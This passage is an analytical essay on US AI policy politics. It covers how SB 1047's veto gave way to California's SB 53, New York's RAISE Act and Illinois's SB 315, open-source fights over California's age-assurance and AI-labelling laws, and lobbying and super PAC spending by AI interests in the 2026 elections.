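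Small developers had wanted assurance that the law would not cover their models, but the governor faulted the bill for leaving them out. A bill that fully met his objection would have covered some of the people who had asked him for a veto. His message does not mention open source, start-ups or liability for modified models.

The message is closer to the small developers' position on regulating how AI is used. Newsom wanted rules that took account of where and how people used AI, and many open-source groups also preferred regulating uses to regulating models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi called that approach "the path of madness", arguing that nobody can enforce restrictions on use after a dangerous system has been released. His objection is reasonable for open-weight models.

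Wiener denied that the risks were speculative. He told KQED that people were already trying to commit the kinds of harm in the bill, and that the question was whether large models should make it easier. Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He opened his argument by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Michigan Public's (2024) report on the veto also cited his concern about burdening companies in a global race.

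Newsom's later decisions are the best evidence of which reasons for his veto mattered. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and reserved its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore does even less about small, dangerous models than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047's narrow focus can't have been decisive in the veto unless he later changed his mind. His request for evidence fits his later actions better, because after the veto he appointed a group of experts to study frontier models, with Fei-Fei Li as one of its three leaders.

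Newsom's veto blocked SB 1047 completely, and small developers had campaigned for it. But OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Pelosi wanted the same result, and Newsom's stated reasons differed from the small developers'. Founders and professors probably made the veto easier to defend, because a governor can side with them more comfortably than with Google. There is no public evidence that Newsom would have signed the bill without their opposition.

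### The laws that passed

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law does not set the standards the plan must meet. It has no shutdown requirement or ban on risky releases, and it creates no right to sue for damages when a model causes harm.

Even this bill became weaker on the way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that Wiener accepted to meet opponents' concerns. They included:

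- no independent audits, which an earlier version required from 2030;
- a revenue threshold of $500 million instead of $100 million;
- a maximum penalty of $1 million instead of $10 million;
- no power for the Attorney General to change which developers the law covers;
- no public disclosure of risk assessments for models that companies use internally.

The higher revenue threshold helped mid-sized companies, and the fourth change protected smaller ones from a future extension of the law. The other three changes mainly helped the largest laboratories.

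New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also had rules on distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output), which could have extended the law to cheaper models. However, MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* named only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as developers likely to be affected.

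Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendments removed the ban and the distillation rule. They also defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and delayed the law's start to 1 January 2027.

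Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as very similar to the other two laws, with the same definitions and thresholds. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, a requirement that was in SB 1047 but that Wiener dropped from SB 53. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

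The table draws on the text of SB 1047, the committee analysis of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's amended *S. 8828*. Some details of SB 315 come from an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE, as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
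| Training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Money test | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Modifiers | Over $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No separate test | No separate test | No separate test |
| Safety plan and risk assessments | Yes | Yes, above the revenue test | Yes, above the revenue test | Yes, above the revenue test |
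| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
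| Opponents | Founders, investors, Meta, OpenAI, Google, open-source groups | Business and technology associations | Andreessen Horowitz, the AI Alliance | Five state senators |

The penalties changed most. For a model with $500 million of training compute, SB 1047 allowed a first penalty of up to $50 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can receive it.

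Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new model, with facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The civil penalties in these laws apply only to developers above both thresholds. Someone who modifies an existing model has none of these duties unless their own use of computing power is enough to make them a frontier developer.

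### Why the later laws passed

A simple explanation is that the later laws did not cover small developers, so the most sympathetic opponents had less reason to object. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) offers some support for this. It lists eight organisations against the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance and TechNet, but no start-up founders, open-source projects or university groups. Some small AI companies, such as Elicit and Depict.ai, supported the bill, as did the University of California. One sponsor told legislators that SB 53 would not burden smaller companies.

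SB 1047, like SB 53, put hardly any burden on small developers. Among start-ups, its final version covered only a few well-funded ones. SB 53's revenue test made this easier to see, because a founder knows whether her company earns $500 million and doesn't have to estimate the cost of a training run. The test may have removed some misunderstanding, but it did not change the legal position of most of the people who had signed the letters against SB 1047.

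The votes don't show the opposition disappearing either. SB 53 passed the California Senate by 37 to 0 in May 2025. After changes meant to satisfy opponents, the Senate approved the final version by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), so at least five senators must have voted for the stronger version and against the weaker one. The final vote was also almost identical to the Senate's 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047. In the Assembly, SB 53 received 59 votes in favour (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), compared with 48 for SB 1047. The Legislature passed both bills, and the main difference was that Newsom signed the second.

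In New York, some groups that speak for open developers continued to oppose safety regulation. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and several universities, paid for advertisements against the RAISE Act even though the bill exempted research at New York's universities. Investors also opposed the bill, and some of them later funded a super PAC that campaigned against one of its sponsors.

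The removal of liability explains more than the revenue threshold does about why the later laws passed. SB 1047 would have let the state stop the release of a dangerous model and sue for damages after a disaster. The laws that passed do neither, and New York's bill lost its ban on risky releases in the agreement that secured the governor's signature. The change mattered to small developers as well as large companies. Small developers had feared losing open-weight models because Meta would have been liable for other people's versions. Removing that liability answered their main objection, which the revenue threshold did not.

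Large companies want protection from liability. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly proposed that developers that published safety plans would not be liable for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. SB 53 offers no such protection, so a victim can still sue under ordinary law.

Lighter duties must have helped as well, though some duties seem to have mattered more than others. Illinois's SB 315 brought back outside audits and still passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). An audit requirement alone therefore doesn't make a bill impossible to pass. The comparison with California is loose. None of the largest AI laboratories has its headquarters in Illinois, so legislators there had less reason to worry that one would leave.

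Support from large laboratories explains SB 53 less well than it explains the laws that copied it. Anthropic backed SB 53, but it had also come to favor SB 1047. Trade associations representing many other large technology companies were still asking for changes to SB 53 days before the final vote. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported RAISE by the time Hochul signed it. A company that already complies with California's law needs to do little more to comply with a similar one in New York, and matching laws are better for it than fifty different ones. The sponsors of SB 53 pointed out that its requirements were close to what the companies were already doing voluntarily.

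The effect of changes in public opinion is the hardest to assess. Polls by groups that favoured SB 1047 had already found majority support for it in 2024, so a shift in opinion probably explains little of Newsom's change of mind a year later. Public opinion may have mattered more in Illinois, where no member of the House wanted to vote against an AI safety bill in 2026.

Newsom also had better political protection the second time. In June 2025 his expert group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 followed much of its advice. Li, an academic, had opposed SB 1047 in the name of open research, and her part in the group's report made it harder to portray SB 53 as an attack on universities and start-ups. She had some influence on the second bill, but through a seat on the governor's panel rather than any organisation of small developers.

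### Regulating companies or models

The three laws combine a test of the model with a test of the company. The company test makes sense because much of what the laws require concerns the whole organisation: how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses models internally, and how it treats employees who report a danger. A company can't do these things for only some of its models.

Revenue is also easier to establish than risk. A company knows its previous year's revenue before it decides to train a model, and the laws include its affiliates' revenue, so a large firm can't escape them by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. A company above the threshold can also afford the fixed costs, since a duty that costs $300,000 a year would take only 0.06% of $500 million in revenue.

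Training compute is becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 names DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model. Based on DeepSeek's published figures, training R1's base model took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the law's threshold. A rule based only on characteristics of the company would not need updating as the relationship between compute and capability changes.

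The objection to a revenue threshold is that revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up can raise billions before it has a customer. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024, within months of its founding and without a product. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 would require it to list the languages the model supports but not to publish how it tests whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. SB 1047 would have required a full safety plan, because its requirements depended on what the company spent.

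Using both tests widens the gap, since the full duties apply only to developers that meet both. A rich company with a specialised and dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP is outside the laws, and so is a non-profit. In 2025 the non-profit Arc Institute published the weights of Evo 2, a DNA model that took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data because of the risk of misuse, but none of these laws would have required this. Newsom warned about this kind of small, specialised model in his veto message.

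Extending the same duties to every small developer would mostly burden those whose models are harmless. A rule covering only models trained on particular biological data would be narrower, and a threshold based on training spending would cover well-funded start-ups that fall below a revenue threshold. Both would give a few more small organisations a direct reason to object.

California's legislators knew about the gap. They wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, after consulting the open-source community among others. The Legislature would have to pass a new law to make those changes, and small developers who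 had little direct stake in SB 1047 might then have a substantial one.

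## Open-source amendments to two California laws in 2026

SB 1047 could hardly have affected small developers directly, but two less famous California laws could. One requires operating systems to ask users their age. The other requires generative AI systems to put a hidden label on the images, video and audio they produce. In 2026 open-source groups asked legislators to amend both laws, objecting to one clause in each. They won an exemption from the age law, while their complaint about the labelling law started a dispute among open-source groups over what their licences mean.

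### Age checks on volunteer operating systems

The Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) is a child-safety law, not an AI safety law. It is relevant here because some of the developers it covered really were small, and the state could have fined a group of volunteers under it.

Newsom signed the act, which Google and Meta supported, in October 2025, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. From January 2027, an operating system must ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then tell app stores and apps which of four brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. This takes little work for a company like Apple, which already runs the accounts and controls the software on every device it sells.

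Linux is a free operating system that many groups distribute in their own versions, and some of these groups are non-profits or a handful of volunteers. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that their systems may have no central user accounts, so complying could mean redesigning the software. The act also seemed to make people responsible for complying if they had merely contributed code that ended up in someone else's operating system. Mynavi News' *カリフォルニア州、LinuxをOSの「年齢確認義務」から除外へ* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Volunteers whose Linux version had 1,000 children among its Californian users could therefore owe $2.5 million for one negligent violation, and they would probably not know how many children used it.

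Open-source organisations, users and developers complained about the act, including System76, which sells Linux computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also complained, and it objected to age checks in general on privacy and free-speech grounds. In February 2026, Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote the act, introduced AB 1856 to amend it. CyberInsider (2026) reports that she did so after hearing the concerns of Linux developers and EFF.

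The exemption was in the bill by May. Under it, an "operating system provider" does not include an entity that distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Other amendments limited the act to finished consumer products, which excluded people who only contribute code, and to operating systems with an account set-up feature.

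At that stage the bill also required web browsers and websites to ask for ages, which EFF considered much worse. EFF withdrew its opposition in July, after legislators dropped that requirement, but still called the underlying law dangerous. Linuxiac's *California's Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* reported that the Senate kept the exemption when it changed the bill. The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 69 to 0 in late August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Suite Of Bills Advancing Child Online-safety Push* (2026).

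This is some of the clearest evidence of small developers' influence in any fight over technology rules. A law that had already passed covered them, they explained why they couldn't comply, and the law's author changed it before it took effect. No investors campaigned in their name. They did have help from EFF, which has professional lawyers and lobbyists. Mondaq credits the exemption to privacy advocates and doesn't mention Linux developers.

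Wicks also lost very little of her law by leaving Linux out, because most children use phones and computers that run software from Apple, Google or Microsoft. Those companies had no obvious reason to fight the exemption, and nobody with money stood to lose much if a few volunteers didn't have to ask users for their birth dates. The small refiners who wanted to keep more lead in their petrol, by contrast, had to face Exxon and Texaco in court.

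Colorado put a similar clause in its own age law. Both exemptions depend on the licence rather than the developer's size, and California's wording may exempt more companies than its drafters intended. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the exemption belongs to the *entity* that distributes a qualifying operating system or application. Microsoft and Google both publish many open-source applications, so they could argue that they are exempt for Windows and Android too. No court has considered this, and a judge would probably resist a reading that left the law with almost nobody to regulate. Still, the drafters could have avoided the question by exempting the product instead of its distributor. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for software and devices, instead largely exempts free software supplied outside commercial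 activity.

Another 2026 California law, AB 1709, bars social media companies from offering addictive features to anyone under 16. According to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, platforms must verify a user's age under AB 1043 before they unlock those features. An adult Linux user whose computer sends no age signal may have to prove her age more intrusively or accept the restricted version.

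### The duty to revoke a licence

The California AI Transparency Act, or SB 942, is a 2024 law against deepfakes that took effect in August 2026. It originally applied to "covered providers", anyone who produced a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a machine-readable label, which the act calls a latent disclosure, in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The label gives the provider's name, the system and the time. Providers must also offer a free tool that lets people check for the label.

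To keep customers from switching off the labels, the act required providers to make their licensees keep the labelling feature. If a provider knew that a licensee had removed it, the provider had to revoke the licence, and the licensee had to stop using the system. However, a developer that has published its weights can withdraw only the legal permission to use them, not the copies people have already downloaded.

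Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the act, proposed to revise it in 2026 with SB 1000. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) describes the bill as it stood after amendments on 9 June. Under that version:

- every licence had to require the system to stay compliant, as far as technically feasible, and let the provider terminate the rights of a licensee whose modifications broke the law;
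- a provider that knew an identifiable licensee had done this had 72 hours to terminate, instead of 96;
- the licensee then had to stop using or sharing the system, including any copies or modified versions;
- the provider did not have to monitor what licensees did.

Two weeks later GitHub announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image-generating models, in asking for changes. According to GitHub's summary of their letter, open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, because people won't build on code if its author can later take it away. A duty to revoke a licence would therefore make a developer choose between obeying the law and honouring the licence. The four companies also said the duty was unnecessary, since the act already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system. They proposed following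 an EU code of practice under which an open-source developer only has to describe good practice in the documentation.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free-software projects and defends their licences, thought this was nonsense. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied on its behalf that the companies were protecting their profits and misreading the licences. The reply came with a template letter for developers to put into their own words and send to Becker. The letter, Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, argues that:

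- none of the companies releases a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence;
- the act's labelling requirements don't contradict anything in such licences;
- even the strictest common licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), already has a clause for situations like this one.

The GPL is a "copyleft" licence, which means anyone who distributes a modified version must give recipients the same freedoms. Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache don't require this.

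### What the licences allow

The companies were right about the wording of several common licences, although the conflict was smaller in practice than they made it sound.

| Licence | Relevant terms | Consequence for SB 1000's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Copyright licence is expressly "perpetual" and "irrevocable" | Direct conflict with a power to terminate |
| MIT and BSD | No mention of revocation; distributors may add terms of their own | Developer can add the required terms, but no longer has the standard licence |
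| GPL version 2 | Rights end for someone who breaks the licence; no further restrictions on recipients | Removing a label breaks no term of the licence |
| GPL version 3 | Irrevocable as long as the user meets its conditions; recipients may delete further restrictions | Same as version 2, and users could delete the terms that California requires |

Kühn accepts that permissive licences are irrevocable but says that a company could satisfy California by releasing its model under the MIT licence with an extra term. That is correct, and it would be easy for a company with a legal department. But a licence that forbids one kind of modification would probably not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and other developers could no longer assume they understood it.

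His argument about the GPL is weaker. It rests on section 12 of version 3 and section 7 of version 2, which cover people whose outside obligations contradict the licence. Under version 3, someone who can't satisfy both "may not convey" the work at all. The GPL therefore resolves the conflict by stopping distribution, which is what an open-source developer wants to avoid. These sections also probably wouldn't bind the company that made the model, because they apply to people who received the work under the GPL, and an owner of all the rights needs no licence to distribute its own work.

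Kühn also points out that the GPL ends automatically for anyone who violates it, so termination is not new to open source. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people document human rights abuses on video, made the same comparison in a letter to Becker. But the GPL lets people modify a program as they like, including by removing a labelling feature, so a user who did that would break Californian law without breaking the licence. As a fallback, Kühn suggests adding a suitable term to the GPL, which is possible, but the Free Software Foundation would have to do it.

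The template letter's second point covers the act's labelling rules only up to section 22757.3(a). It leaves out the hardest part, the revocation clause in 22757.3(b), which is the subdivision the companies had objected to. Only the appeal to the GPL addresses that clause.

The Conservancy has a better case when it asks who would be affected. ChatGPT and GitHub's Copilot are not open source by any definition, and GitHub's announcement named no system whose release the clause would prevent. But some models do raise the problem. Black Forest Labs has published the weights of one of its image generators, FLUX.1 [schnell], under Apache 2.0. The model isn't open source in the strict sense, because its training data is unpublished, but the conflict remains because the irrevocable licence covers the weights. Kühn also complains that GitHub gave no example of a release that the existing act had thwarted,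 but he wrote in July, a month before the act took effect.

The Build, an engineer's blog, argues that the clause is close to harmless for open weights because a developer who lets anyone download a model has no identifiable licensees and no duty to look for any. This holds for most downloads, but a start-up that boasts of having removed the labels would be easy to identify. The requirement to put terms in the licence would also apply to every release, even if nobody misbehaved. On a plain reading, Black Forest Labs couldn't have used an unmodified Apache licence for FLUX if the law covered it. Responding to a known violation would be less of a burden, since the provider would mostly have to send the offender a notice. GitHub's summary omits that this duty arises only when the provider knows of a violation by someone it can identify.

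WITNESS called termination the only tool against a licensee that strips out the labels, and said that most labels are lost after a system is released. This was a strong argument under the original act, because a modifier with fewer than a million users had no duties. SB 1000 removed the user threshold, so a modifier that publishes an altered system becomes a covered provider, and the state can fine it directly. The termination clause would still matter for people who alter a system for their own use and post its output, although a notice from the original developer seems unlikely to stop them.

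### How SB 1000 ended

Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect the same day. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) confirms that the threshold of a million users no longer applies. The revocation clause was still in the draft in mid-August, when WITNESS asked legislators not to change it. The National Law Review's summary of the signed law doesn't mention the clause, so it is unclear whether the companies won a concession on it in the last two weeks of the session.

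The June amendments came before their letter, so the letter can't have caused them. The committee wrote that the new language would make the bill compatible with common licensing practices, so someone must have raised the issue by then. The four companies may have done so privately. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, also lobbied on the bill. It complained that developers would have to police their customers, which is much the same objection but not specific to open-source licences.

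Disability Rights California, another group with a narrow objection, did better. It told the committee in June that some people who can't speak use AI voices, and that a label could mark their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. Becker didn't want an outright exemption at the time because he feared bad actors would exploit it. But until 2029, the signed law exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology.

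The loss of the threshold affects small developers far more than the revocation clause does. Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California is now a covered provider. The Build gives the example of a hobbyist who adapts Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and posts the result in a public repository. TechInformed reports a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, so leaving a non-compliant model online for 30 days could cost $150,000. The hobbyist can direct users to someone else's checking tool instead of building one. Developers of text models have little to do, because the labels are required only for images, video and audio.

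The labels themselves are a harder problem. The August draft required them to be extremely difficult to remove, but a person who has the weights can often disable the labelling code in an afternoon. Providers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible. According to The Build, the draft didn't settle whether this excuses open-weight developers from the requirement or makes it illegal for them to publish their models. The first reading is more likely, since the legislature gave no sign of wanting to ban open-weight image models, but a hobbyist can't afford a lawyer to confirm it.

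From January 2027, hosts cannot knowingly offer a system for download if it doesn't add the labels. Under the old threshold, this rule would have applied to the systems of perhaps a dozen companies. It now covers every image, video or audio generator on Hugging Face. The easiest way for hosts to protect themselves may be to demand a declaration from each uploader or block downloads in California.

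### Expert advice from both sides

Slater, who sees the California debates as a success for open source, thinks such changes take technical and legal expertise that many projects don't have. Even for AB 1856, someone had to follow the bill for seven months, through several rounds of amendments, while another part of it threatened browsers and websites. SB 1000 required even closer reading. The Build found that the August draft had moved the rule against terminated licensees to a new subdivision, but the provision letting the state enforce it still cited the old one.

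The objection to the age law was much easier to act on, because it rested on a fact about how people make software. A legislator can confirm that a version of Linux has no accounts without understanding copyright. To judge the dispute over SB 1000, she would have had to compare the GPL with a draft statute while two respected groups contradicted each other. WITNESS told legislators to rely on the Conservancy. That advice spared them the comparison but gave them the weaker reading of the GPL.

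Both sides claimed to know what was good for open source. The four companies called themselves an open-source coalition, but Microsoft owns GitHub, and the new duties on hosts apply to both GitHub and Hugging Face. The Conservancy has no product to protect, but it has been urging developers to leave GitHub for some time and repeated that advice at the top of its reply. Neither group offered evidence of what most open-source developers thought. The committee's June analysis listed no open-source projects among the organisations that took a position.

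Hobbyists who share image models had the most to lose from the new definition of a covered provider. The definition was already in the bill when the two groups began arguing, but neither GitHub's announcement nor Kühn's reply mentions it.

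## Who speaks for small developers

In Washington, many small developers write to government agencies, which costs almost nothing. Lobbying and election campaigns cost far more, so small developers have relied on wealthier allies for those, especially the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its founders have also paid for a campaign to have federal law override state AI laws. Most small developers would gain little from the proposal now before Congress, because the state laws it would override hardly apply to them.

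### Comments to federal agencies

American agencies ask the public for written comments before they make a rule, and sometimes before they have decided whether to propose one. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models. President Biden had ordered the inquiry, which received 332 comments.

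*Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, counts 241 individuals among those who answered an NTIA request for comment. They made up 74% of respondents, compared with 36% in Australia. The paper's figures imply 326 respondents in total, so the request was almost certainly the open-weights inquiry. A third of the individuals were anonymous, and nobody can tell how many of them develop models.

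The agency considered restricting the publication of weights, promoting it, or monitoring the models and preparing to respond to specific risks. In July NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring, with no restrictions on "currently available systems". It mentioned the benefits of open weights to small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency's main reason for its recommendation was that the evidence was too limited to predict what future models could do or to measure how much risk open weights add.

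Open-source developers got the answer they wanted, but this is weak evidence of their influence. NTIA had not proposed a restriction that their comments could have removed, and it could only advise the president. Meta, which had far more resources, wanted the same answer. Small developers also had less directly at stake than the number of comments suggests, because Biden's order concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters. A restriction would mostly have cut off their access to the large models they build on, while leaving them free to publish their own.

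*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies. The researchers used a language model to extract the citations from 2,664 comments and tested its accuracy on documents they had marked up by hand. They then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant. The table shows how many sources each group would cite in a comment of average length, calculated from the study's ratios.

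| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles cited, relative to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Companies | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil-society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times |

In their written comments, companies cited less than every group except individuals, which counts against some critics' fear that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence nobody else can match. But a company may not need many citations to be persuasive. Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether the comments changed anything, and earlier research they cite found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also put two-person start-ups in the same category as Google.

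Individuals did worst, even though the study left most of them out. Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, because earlier work suggested that such comments rarely have much substance. They also removed copies of form letters, which other researchers had found to have little effect on rules. As Olson would expect, a scattered group can produce short notes and form letters most easily, but an agency can easily ignore them. Supplement users had more success with form letters in the 1990s because they sent them to members of Congress, who needed their votes.

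A specific suggestion has a better chance of influencing a rule. In *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of 42.3 million comments on federal rules of all kinds, agencies adopted commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time when they rewrote a provision. A hobbyist might ask a chatbot to draft the comment, but the language models tested on the dataset mostly repeated points that government and industry commenters had made, even when told to write as someone else.

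### The "Little Tech" argument

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is the best-known lobbyist for AI start-ups, which it calls "little tech". In a 2024 Wall Street Journal op-ed, the firm complained about a new board that would advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI. None of the board's 22 members came from a start-up, and the smallest organisation represented was worth about $1 billion.

In its op-ed, the firm starts, like R Street Institute, from the point that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small developers. It argues that large companies can therefore use and even praise open-source work, knowing that regulation will take effect once an open model threatens their business. It compares this with Microsoft's attacks on the security of Linux, which former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer called a cancer. It concludes that the true purpose of AI regulation is to suppress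 open source and deter competitors.

The point about costs is sound for any rule that covers small developers, but the Microsoft precedent doesn't establish anyone's motives today. The op-ed also quotes a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that nobody can take back an open model after its release. It doesn't address this warning, and instead claims that many studies have found open models no riskier than closed ones. A few months later NTIA, which favoured openness, judged that there was too little evidence to measure the added risk.

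Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in large AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an opinion piece by a supporter of AI safety rules, complains that Marc Andreessen's political spending "just so happens to benefit his firm's gigantic AI portfolio". The firm can still be a sincere ally of start-ups, since it loses money if a rule ruins them. But their interests differ when legislators offer to exempt small developers, because the exemption wouldn't cover the large companies in the firm's portfolio.

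The fund in the earlier example owned 20% of each of 400 start-ups, so it stood to lose $24 million from a rule that cost each of them $300,000. If it also owned 1% of a laboratory worth $500 billion, and the rule reduced the laboratory's value by 1%, the fund would lose another $50 million. Exempting small developers would remove the $24 million loss and the start-ups' reason to object. But the fund would still stand to lose the $50 million, so it would have good reason to keep fighting the rule and to keep talking about start-ups while doing so. These numbers are invented, but venture funds do make most of their profits from a few very large successes.

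Other opponents of strict rules have their own lobbyists. According to Transformer, Meta had thirty lobbyists working on AI in 2024, and IBM had about ten full-time. Transformer also describes IBM's AI Alliance as little more than a lobbying operation, which is probably too harsh, since the alliance's members include universities.

Spending is harder to compare than staff, because federal lobbying reports give a client's total without dividing it by subject. Meta's total, for example, includes its lobbying on privacy and children's safety. By law, American charities that speak for open-source developers, such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, can do only a limited amount of lobbying and can't support candidates for office.

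### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the main super PAC opposing strict AI rules, began in August 2025. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework to override stricter state laws, and it has separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans.

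Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings, reports that the lead committee raised $75.1 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million of this, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and everyone else gave about $100,000. NOTUS lists Perplexity, a search company worth billions of dollars, among the group's other donors. Small developers could have given to the group's non-profit arm, which doesn't have to name its donors, but four people paid for most of the campaign, making it an unusually clear example of Olson's privileged group.

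Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). It didn't depend on small donors either. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

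| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Citation Needed counts only $37.3 million of spending by Leading the Future, in 50 races, so the totals depend on what one includes.

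Leading the Future's most famous victory was Bores's primary defeat in June. But his supporters at Public First had spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, so money alone can't explain the result. Leading the Future also lost some of its funding over the campaign against Bores. OpenAI employees objected to it, and Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, an investor who had given $500,000, said in October that he would not donate again.

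The number of winning candidates is a poor measure of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and little record on AI. Both networks also avoided most close contests in November. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis, which found that the two largest networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

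Leading the Future and a linked committee spent over $4 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost a normally safe seat. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

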